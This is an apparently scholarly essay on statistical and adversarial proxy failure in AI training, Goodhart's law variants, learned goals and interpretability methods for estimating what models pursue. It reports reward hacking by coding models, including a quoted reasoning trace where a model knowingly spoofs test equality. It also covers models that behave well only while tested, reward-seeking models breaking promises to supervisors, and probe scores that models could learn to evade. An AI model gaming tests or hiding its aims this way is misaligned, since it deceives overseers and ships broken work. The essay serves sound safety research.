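# Studying what AI systems have learned to pursue, as a safeguard against statistical and adversarial proxy failure

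## Proxies and the two ways they fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they actually want, which is called the intended goal. Exam scores are a proxy for learning, and the length of a waiting list is a proxy for the quality of a hospital. Developers of artificial intelligence rely on proxies more than most people because training needs a number to increase, and no instrument measures whether an answer is honest or a program works. A proxy fails when the measurement improves but the intended goal does not.

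A proxy can fail for purely statistical reasons, or because a person or system with other aims games it. One line of research tries to find out what a trained AI system actually pursues by examining its inner workings as well as its behaviour. One hope is that knowing this would protect against both kinds of failure.

### How a language model learns

Most of these systems are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. When the model makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model practices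 predicting the next piece of a text, and in doing so picks up broad knowledge of language and the world. Post-training then shapes this ability, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards or penalties for its outputs and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

Developers can train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use its prediction as the reward. In mathematics and programming, they can instead base the reward on software that checks the answer directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward from software is less safe than it looks. It is objective, but it covers only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

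Weights stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input, on the way to its output. In a transformer, the design behind most leading models, every piece of the input text has its own long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through the layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step as

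h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, Attn_ℓ is what the layer brings in from other positions in the text, and MLP_ℓ is the result of further processing at the same position. Halfway through the network, then, the vector is a running total of what the layers have added so far. Researchers can record it, search it for signs of a particular concept, or alter it and watch how the output changes.

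### A coding model and its tests

Programming offers an unusually clear example of the gap between proxy and goal. Developers check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests suit reinforcement learning because they are deterministic and easy to run at scale, as *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) notes, but a model can exploit them if the designers leave openings. When a coding model earns reward for passing an incomplete set of tests, passing them is a proxy for the intended goal of writing code that works.

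Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven language models on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. They gave each program the models wrote two scores between 0 and 1. The proxy reward, R, was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete suite, and the gold score, R*, was the share it passed in the complete suite. Training used only R. The incomplete suite also had three loopholes that the researchers knew about: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test run early, or plant a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

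Beigi and colleagues used the two scores to sort programs. They classed a program as a hack if R was at least 0.8 and R* was below 0.1, and as honest and robust if both scores were at least 0.8. Programs between these groups passed the incomplete suite but did only part of the real job, and the researchers called them narrow-honest. Reward hacking is the general term for earning high proxy reward while failing the intended task, but the narrow-honest programs show that a model can also fall short of the task without exploiting a loophole.

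Other laboratories have built variants. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a "leaky" evaluator gives the reward and a strict one is used only for auditing. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured hacking on tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests.

All of these set-ups rely on the experimenters having information that the reward does not capture. Designers outside the laboratory rarely have a complete held-out test suite, and if they had one they would train on it. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap for an input x and an output y as Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy reward. Nobody observes r*, so the gap cannot be computed directly.

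### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general principle comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

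How badly a proxy fails depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects or searches for high values of the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model in which a regulator has a true goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts only states of the world where M reaches a threshold c. Raising c raises the pressure. Reinforcement learning applies pressure by repeatedly moving a model's outputs towards whatever scored well. Wang and colleagues observe that high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Later, strong optimization pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's development, and superficial features can dominate their scores.

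Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which Garrabrant had listed in an earlier post.

Regressional failure is the mildest and most common. If the metric equals the goal plus some random error, selecting for a high metric also selects for high error, so the top scorers predictably do worse on the goal than on the metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, if a hundred candidate programs are scored on an incomplete test suite, the winner may have come first because the tests missed its bugs. The size of the effect depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error does little harm,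 while error with a heavy enough tail can make goal and metric negatively correlated among the top scores.

In extremal failure, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings stop tracking wind damage. Their paper distinguishes two causes. The rule linking metric to goal may have been a simplification that fit only the observed range, or the world may work differently beyond some boundary. Tests designed to catch ordinary human mistakes provide little evidence about a program that stores the expected answers and looks them up. *Embedded Agency* regards extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can come suddenly as a system scales up.

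In causal failure, an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner who reads a wind map and builds many windmills in the best spot will slow the wind there and make the map inaccurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to language models. If long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no better. The crudest form is to set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades or a program tampers with the testing software.

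Adversarial failure involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In the standard example, which is probably embellished, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe how this failure can happen without the regulator offering any such incentive. The agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts beforehand so that the regulator's selection serves the agent's goals. A coding model like this would pass every test because passing leads to deployment, and would put its flaws in places the tests don't cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out of its predictions on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies, and cautioned that its results might not hold once models became capable of them.

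### Statistical and adversarial failure

Regressional, extremal and causal failures can arise from nothing more than a selection rule, an unfamiliar region or a clumsy intervention. It makes sense to group them as statistical proxy failure, in which optimization breaks the link between proxy and goal without any agent working against the designers. In adversarial proxy failure, an agent with aims of its own exploits the proxy and may conceal that it does so. The literature has tended to make the same division. The post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* takes up the adversarial case, which its author had deliberately left out of an earlier discussion of the others.

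*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme defines regressional and extremal failure, and perhaps causal failure, statistically but defines adversarial failure in terms of agents. This makes it hard to prove that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The essay's author later accepted this because no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law, but still doubts that regressional failure belongs under the law. Seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than shorter ones, so height is no worse a measure than it was. That is a fair point about the name, but an untested bug in the winning program is still a shortfall for the designer who has to ship it.

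Manheim's reply beneath the essay is more useful here. He holds that failures among several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Similarly, in his paper with Garrabrant, a hostile agent does damage by creating an extremal effect, worsening a regressional one or intervening causally. On this reading, "adversarial" names a source of failure, while the other three labels name mechanisms. The mixed vocabulary then matters less, because the two-way division depends only on whether an agent's own aims cause the failure.

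That question can be hard to answer from the outside. Beigi and colleagues reproduce a model's reasoning about a sorting task at several points in training. At step 20 the model sorts the list. By step 40 it returns the object that counts as equal to anything, and its reasoning treats this as a way to match the target. At step 140 it uses the same trick, but its reasoning now states that the trick spoofs equality without sorting, that the tests will still accept it, and that the model will submit it. In both cases the tests pass and the list isn't sorted. Step 40 looks like statistical failure, since training had found a high-scoring output. Step 140 is closer to the cobra breeders, though recognising a loophole is weaker than having an independent aim, and the model wrote its reasoning out in the open. We can't tell from the score which description is right, but we might if we knew what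 the model was trying to bring about.

### The case in five premises

A learned goal is, roughly, what a trained system tends to bring about across situations, including ones it never met in training. A goal estimate is a claim about what a system pursues, together with the evidence for it. Barez and colleagues remark that many interpretability studies take for granted that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Applied to proxies, the case for the assumption has five premises:

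1. A trained system has a learned goal definite enough to estimate.
2. A goal estimate tells us more than ordinary behavioural tests do.
3. When a proxy fails statistically, a goal estimate gives warning before the damage shows.
4. When a proxy fails adversarially, a goal estimate reveals what behaviour conceals.
5. A goal estimate stays accurate when training, or the system itself, works against it.

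If all five hold, one investment, in finding out what systems pursue, pays off against both kinds of failure.

Each premise can fail separately. The coding model may pursue working code or passing tests, but it may instead have only a bundle of habits that different prompts trigger, which would leave little to estimate. Even if it has a definite goal, estimating that goal has to be worth the effort. Behavioural evidence comes from a system's inputs and outputs, including its answers about itself, while internal evidence comes from its activations, weights or gradients (the signals training uses to adjust the weights). Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, so internal evidence can reveal differences that those outputs do not. They also report that such analysis is resource-intensive and often incomplete, so it should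 be compared with putting the same effort into better tests.

Studying what a model pursues can give early warning of statistical failure only when the failure results from what the model pursues. For example, it could reveal that a model has shifted from trying to write working code to trying to pass the tests. It would give no warning of a program that passes by luck despite a bug the tests don't cover, because a model that pursues only working code can produce such a program. To expose an adversarial model, an estimate of what it pursues must draw on evidence the model does not control, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends.

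The premise that goal estimates are accurate is questionable because an estimate is itself a measurable proxy for something nobody observes directly. If developers train a model until the estimate looks good, Goodhart's law applies to the estimate too.

The conclusion also requires the same methods to protect against both statistical and adversarial failure. A monitor to detect an ordinary coding model drifting towards merely passing its tests could turn out to need different tools, data and researchers from an audit to uncover a model's hidden aims. There would then be two investments to justify.

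## What it means for a trained system to have a goal

The case for studying learned goals depends on a trained system having a goal definite enough to estimate. People use the word "goal" for several different things, and the coding model shows how easy they are to confuse.

The reward signal, here the share of the incomplete tests that a program passes, is part of the training set-up and is not used after training ends. The signal reinforces whatever the model did to earn it, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The capability to exploit the tests is separate from both the signal and the reinforced behaviour, since a model may know how to fake a pass and never do it, or do it only on request.

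A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. "When the tests contradict the written instructions, this model writes special cases for the tests" describes a disposition but leaves open why the model has it. A learned goal is an outcome that the system tends to bring about by different means as circumstances change, so it can explain several dispositions at once. Suppose the designers change the tests so that special cases no longer pass. A model with only the disposition keeps writing them anyway. A model whose goal is to pass the tests looks for another loophole or, if it finds none, writes code that works. A model that pursued working code all along would also write code that works, so this last response doesn't show the designers which of the two goals the model has.

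### Objectives and habits

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for itself in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, unlike the person who designed it. If training produces a neural network that runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses its mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective directly. The training algorithm selects networks on a base objective, such as expected reward, so any mesa-objective that does well in training can survive.

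This differs from the behavioural objective, which is what a system appears to optimize when seen from outside. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, because one can always write a function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else, though such a function is useless.

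A learned goal, meaning what a system tends to bring about across situations, falls between these two ideas. Knowing the goal has to let us predict behaviour that nobody has recorded yet, which knowing the bottle cap's function cannot do. A learned goal does not require internal search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so it seems unwise to include search in the definition.

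Some researchers doubt that reward becomes a system's objective. They see reward as a training event that strengthens the computations that came before it. If a model is rewarded after thinking about sorting a list and then sorting it, it becomes more inclined to think about sorting lists. That update does not point the model towards reward itself, which the model may never have represented. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied high reward. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction, yet most people do not organise their lives around their number of descendants.

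Both accounts imply that designers cannot determine a system's goal from its reward function. They differ on whether the system is more likely to contain a represented objective or a collection of habits that situations trigger. Language models complicate the habit account because pre-training teaches them about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. If a model already reasons about its grader, training can reinforce that reasoning like any other, and some who hold the habit account now accept this.

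### The agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

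In training, the CoinRun agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to move right, so the training data could not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, and the faulty proxy was in what the agent learned. The agent therefore scored low in the new situation on the same reward that had trained it, whereas a coding model that games its tests scores high because the tests don't accurately measure what the designers want.

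The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Training had also given the agent a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on them. The agent therefore had two different proxies for the coin, moving right in its behavior and the wall in its critic's estimates. Someone who inferred its goal from the critic would have predicted its movements wrongly.

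Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. The failure was harder to remove in mazes, where an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese appeared in training was quite large.

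Success rates alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs right will often hit a coin on the way, so the gap may reflect only that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a test to tell a wrong goal from no goal. They compare the probability of an observed path τ under two hypotheses:

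p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The agent hypothesis, p_agt, is that the system pursues some reward function R. The probability of the system's behaviour under this hypothesis is an average over candidate reward functions, weighted by a prior η(R). The device hypothesis, p_dev, is that the system follows a fixed rule d for choosing its moves. A system counts as goal-directed if the agent hypothesis makes its behaviour more probable than the device hypothesis does. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

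The researchers admit that the calculation does not scale, because a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and the sums soon become intractable. It does show that the first premise requires a goal to predict a system's behaviour better than a list of rules would.

### Why behaviour underdetermines a goal

The permeable wall could separate "move right" from "move to the wall", but some rival goals survive every test. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how far behaviour can pin down a reward function even with unlimited data. A long-known example takes a few lines. Let R₁(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, let γ, between 0 and 1, discount later rewards, and let Φ assign any number to each state. Define

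R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

The total reward under R₂ is the total under R₁ minus an amount that depends only on the starting state. The agent cannot change that amount, so the same policy is best under both. If Φ is high beside the wall, R₂ seems to reward the agent for approaching the wall, but it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves.

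This ambiguity does no harm, because two goals that never lead to different choices do not need telling apart. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity is a problem only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different outcomes in the intended use. They also note that changing the reward for an impossible transition does not affect behaviour, which is more worrying because the transition may later become possible. For example, a coding model in a sealed sandbox cannot alter a live payment system, so its behaviour in the sandbox is compatible with any attitude to doing so, and this ambiguity starts to matter once someone gives the model access.

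Inferring a goal also requires an assumption about competence, because inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour using a model of how the system plans. If an agent runs past a coin, we cannot tell from that run alone whether it is pursuing something else or pursues coins but failed to recognise one in an unfamiliar place.

### Estimating objectives despite the ambiguity

One response to underdetermination is to measure it. In *The Alignment Auditor* (presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference), Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over objectives instead of one best guess. They give the same prompts to a baseline language model and to a version that reinforcement learning has made less toxic, then pair each detoxified completion o⁺ with the baseline completion o⁻. They represent each completion as a list of features φ(o), taken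 from the model's internal vectors, and assume that reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(o) = θ·φ(o). The task is to infer the weights θ.

The starting distribution favours no feature over any other. Each pair then serves as evidence through the formula

P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻ | θ) = σ(α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))),

which gives the probability that o⁺ beats o⁻ if the weights are θ. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how sharply preference follows reward. Bayes' theorem combines the starting distribution with the evidence into a posterior, which gives more weight to values of θ that explain the pairs well. A wide posterior means that many different objectives fit. Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds, used each round's posterior as the starting point for the next, and watched the distribution narrow.

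They also tested what happens when a model is trained on a poorly determined estimate of the goal. When they trained the baseline model on the average objective after round 1, it learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Training on objectives from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. Such an estimate can evidently fail under optimization like any other proxy when it is poorly determined.

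The spread of the inferred reward distribution was also useful. The researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to pick out the resulting completions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a toxicity classifier that read only the text scored about 0.55 to 0.58, while the variance of the inferred reward scored about 0.86 to 0.88.

A narrow posterior can still be wrong. Five rounds of updating produced a much narrower distribution than one round, but both ranked about three quarters of the pairs correctly. The method considers only weighted sums of fixed features, so the narrowing does not show whether the real objective has that form. Bou and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, and also that they used a classifier as the ground truth and worked with small to mid-sized models. Their completions were about 20 tokens long, or roughly a sentence each. The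 researchers also knew in advance what training had targeted, which an auditor of an unfamiliar coding model would not.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, state objectives in plain language. Their method, Obj-Disco, breaks a reward signal down into a short weighted list. It needs the signal itself and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers saved during training. At each step it does the following:

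1. It finds prompts where the objectives discovered so far explain the reward worst.
2. It shows a language model how the responses to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and asks for a description of the trend.
3. It picks the description that most reduces the unexplained reward.
4. It keeps that description only if a panel of judge models can score responses by it consistently and the scores follow a predictable trend over training.

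For one reward model meant to promote helpfulness, the list contained clear, specific practical advice (weight 0.35) and longer responses (0.27). It also contained more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08), which developers would want to know.

Chen and colleagues claim that the method consistently captures over 90% of reward behaviour. They calculate this figure by training one model on the discovered objectives and another on the true reward, scoring both with the true reward, and dividing the first model's score by the second's. A result of 0.9 means that the first model earns 90% as much reward as the second, not that the list of discovered objectives is 90% complete. The formula also does not subtract what the model would have earned with no training, so the ratio may make the list look better than it is. An objective with a small weight could be missing from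 the list without lowering the ratio much, and the permissiveness objective had the smallest weight of the three.

Obj-Disco's results were less impressive on the direct test of finding misaligned objectives. Over 34 runs on the helpfulness example, it found one 58.8% of the time, compared with 44.1% for a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance and lower rates for the other methods. Human participants who saw sample responses and picked the underlying objective from four options were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

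Obj-Disco relies on other language models to propose objectives, score responses and screen descriptions. A model also decided which objectives counted as misaligned in the 34 runs. Even the known true objectives in the controlled experiments were scores from a judge model. A trait that such models tend to overlook could therefore be missed at every stage. Chen and colleagues list judge bias among the main limitations, along with the amount of computation required.

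Neither method avoids the CoinRun problem. On levels like those in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explain the reward equally well, so a method applied only to such levels cannot distinguish between them. Obj-Disco describes what training encouraged, which is good evidence about a learned goal but does not establish what the model will pursue elsewhere.

### Goals that depend on the situation

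Under the definition of a learned goal, some outcome stays constant while situations vary. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with no such constant outcome. Langosco and colleagues had trained it in mazes where the cheese was always in a small area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

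Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They predicted its choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the cheese to the fork in steps, and from the cheese to the fork in a straight line. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the network to pursue it.

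A goal estimate for this network has to be conditional and include an error rate. The network tends to go for cheese when cheese is close and for the corner otherwise. The estimate is still useful because it helps predict where the network is likely to go wrong, but it becomes less useful as the number of conditions grows. If it needs a separate condition for every observed action, it is only a list of rules, and the system is better described as a device than as an agent. A coding model that cheats in one programming language but not in another would also need a conditional estimate.

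Another hard case is a system that pursues whatever it expects its graders to reward, so that its behaviour varies while its goal stays the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

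To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of it further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. The researchers did this with checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

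This is hard to explain by fixed habits alone, because the two copies differed only in what they had learned from the documents. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points, so reinforcing a particular behaviour had apparently strengthened something more general. But neither result shows that a model values reward for its own sake. Reward-seeking models include both those that want approval as an end and those that seek it to protect some other aim, and the two kinds could behave very differently once oversight stops.

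"Does what the grader rewards" is a legitimate estimate of a model's goal, but it predicts little unless we also know what the model believes about the grader. The same coding model might write working code when it expects a strict hidden test suite and exploit loopholes when it expects a lax one. If it believes nobody is grading, the estimate doesn't predict what it will do.

A conversation can also change what a model pursues. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a hand-picked example in which a user asks for an odd number, a block of metadata reveals a grader that rewards even ones, and the model follows the grader. Some changes are desirable. If a user asks for a rough prototype and later for production code, the assistant's goal should change too. An estimate of such a system's goals could describe how it adopts them, including whose wishes prevail when they conflict. The set-up in The Alignment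 Auditor can't show this because it uses only one short reply to each prompt.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, since a model may try to please the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders during a long task with tools. The first premise needs the same qualification. A trained system can have a goal definite enough to estimate, but whoever makes the estimate has to state the range of situations it applies to. Evidence that the coding model pursues working code in short exercises is only weak evidence about what it will pursue over several hours in a company's codebase.

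## What internal evidence adds to watching behaviour

To learn more about what a coding model pursues, its developers can watch it in more situations or look inside it. Looking inside is worth the effort only if it reveals something that watching does not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Developers can therefore test whether internal evidence adds anything by giving two people the same record of the model's behaviour, giving one of them internal evidence as well, and comparing how well each predicts what the model does next.

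Internal evidence can support the claim that a model represents a concept, meaning that its activations carry information about it, or the claim that the concept drives a decision, meaning that the output would change if that representation did. A coding model that has read an incomplete test suite may well represent the gaps in the tests whether it exploits them or writes code that also handles the untested cases. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what drives the code it writes.

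### Questions and prefilled answers

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to ask it. An auditor might ask, for example, why the model's sorting function returns an object that counts as equal to anything. The written answer is behavioural evidence, and an internal method is worth using only if it works better than asking.

A stronger version is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. If the reply opens with "yes, because", the model will most likely go on to give a reason, even if it would otherwise offer none. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that prefilling was the best behavioural method against a set of models trained to keep secrets.

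The reason a model gives may have nothing to do with how it reached its decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from data about itself, and another learned from data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

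### Methods that read what a model represents

A probe is a small classifier, or a fixed direction, applied to a model's activations to detect one concept. To build the simplest kind, researchers collect inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not, run the model on both, and average the activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector is the difference between the two averages,

r = μ₊ − μ₋,

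and dividing it by its length gives a unit direction, r̂ = r/‖r‖. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses this construction with the activation at the last position of each input. For a new input with activation h, the score is the dot product r̂·h, which measures how far h extends in that direction. If μ₊ came from programs that tamper with the tests and μ₋ from programs that do not, a high score on a new program suggests tampering.

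A probe's score does not prove that the model uses the concept the probe was trained to detect. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Activations have so many dimensions that spurious correlations are easy to find. For example, if the tampering programs in the sample were longer than the others, the probe would partly measure length. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses on data unlike the data that produced them. The score becomes even harder to trust if developers use it as a training signal, because the model may learn to lower the score while keeping the behaviour.

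Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this limit. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The d's are the directions, usually called features, and the f's are their strengths. Most strengths are zero for any one input, so an activation becomes a short list of active features. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

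Rebuilding a model's activations from a dictionary loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. A dictionary may also lack the concept an auditor needs. Dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. The labels are also weak evidence, because people can find a plausible description for the texts that most strongly activate an arbitrary direction.

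To choose its next word, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix that gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from partway through the network. Because each layer adds to a running total, the result is roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. For a yes-or-no question, an auditor might see "yes" become the highest-scoring word halfway through. This method captures the vector's direct effect on the output but misses its effects through later layers.

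Activation oracles give their results in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model, usually a further-trained copy of the model under study, that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. The auditor's prompt contains a question and some placeholders. At each placeholder, the method changes the oracle's own early-layer vector h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is an activation from the model under study. The added term points in the direction of v but has the length of h, so vectors from different sources arrive at the same scale. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. These asked the oracle to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, to classify texts, and to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it had been given.

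In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and compared the logits of the two answers. They asked the question with the options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured the option listed last. It is hard to know where an oracle's answer came from, because an oracle can reconstruct the text surrounding an activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate. An auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing from such an answer.

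Probes, sparse autoencoders and oracles show at best that a concept is represented. The logit lens shows a little more, because it follows one route from a vector to the output, but like the others, it doesn't test what would happen if the vector were different.

### Methods that test what drives a decision

Activation patching runs that test. Researchers give a model the prompt "the capital of France is" and, while it runs, overwrite one component's activation with the value it had for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information on which the answer depends. For a component n, an original input x and a patch input x′, the causal effect is

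c(n) = E[ L(x with n(x) replaced by n(x′)) − L(x) ],

where L is some measure of the output, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, and E is the average over many pairs of inputs.

Each component needs its own run of the model, which is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. The estimate is

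ĉ(n) = E[ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n ].

The gradient ∂L/∂n is the rate at which L changes when n changes slightly. The formula treats this rate as constant across the whole gap between the two activations, but in a deep network it often varies.

Relevance patching keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with a less noisy coefficient. It computes this coefficient by passing the output score backwards through the layers and dividing it among their inputs, using rules that treat some of the nonlinear parts as constants and aim to preserve the total. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with full activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model had to work out who received an object. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the correlation with the effects measured by full activation patching was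 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

Researchers can also run the backward pass all the way to the input. Gradient attribution scores each word by the size of the output's gradient with respect to that word, which gives the auditor a list of words ranked by how sensitive the decision is to them.

Ablation tests a concept vector by removing it. At every layer and position, the researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

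h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂.

If researchers remove the "tampering" direction and the coding model stops planting configuration files but still writes good code, the direction probably caused the tampering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that Arditi and colleagues similarly removed a direction linked to refusing requests, and that refusals returned when they put it back.

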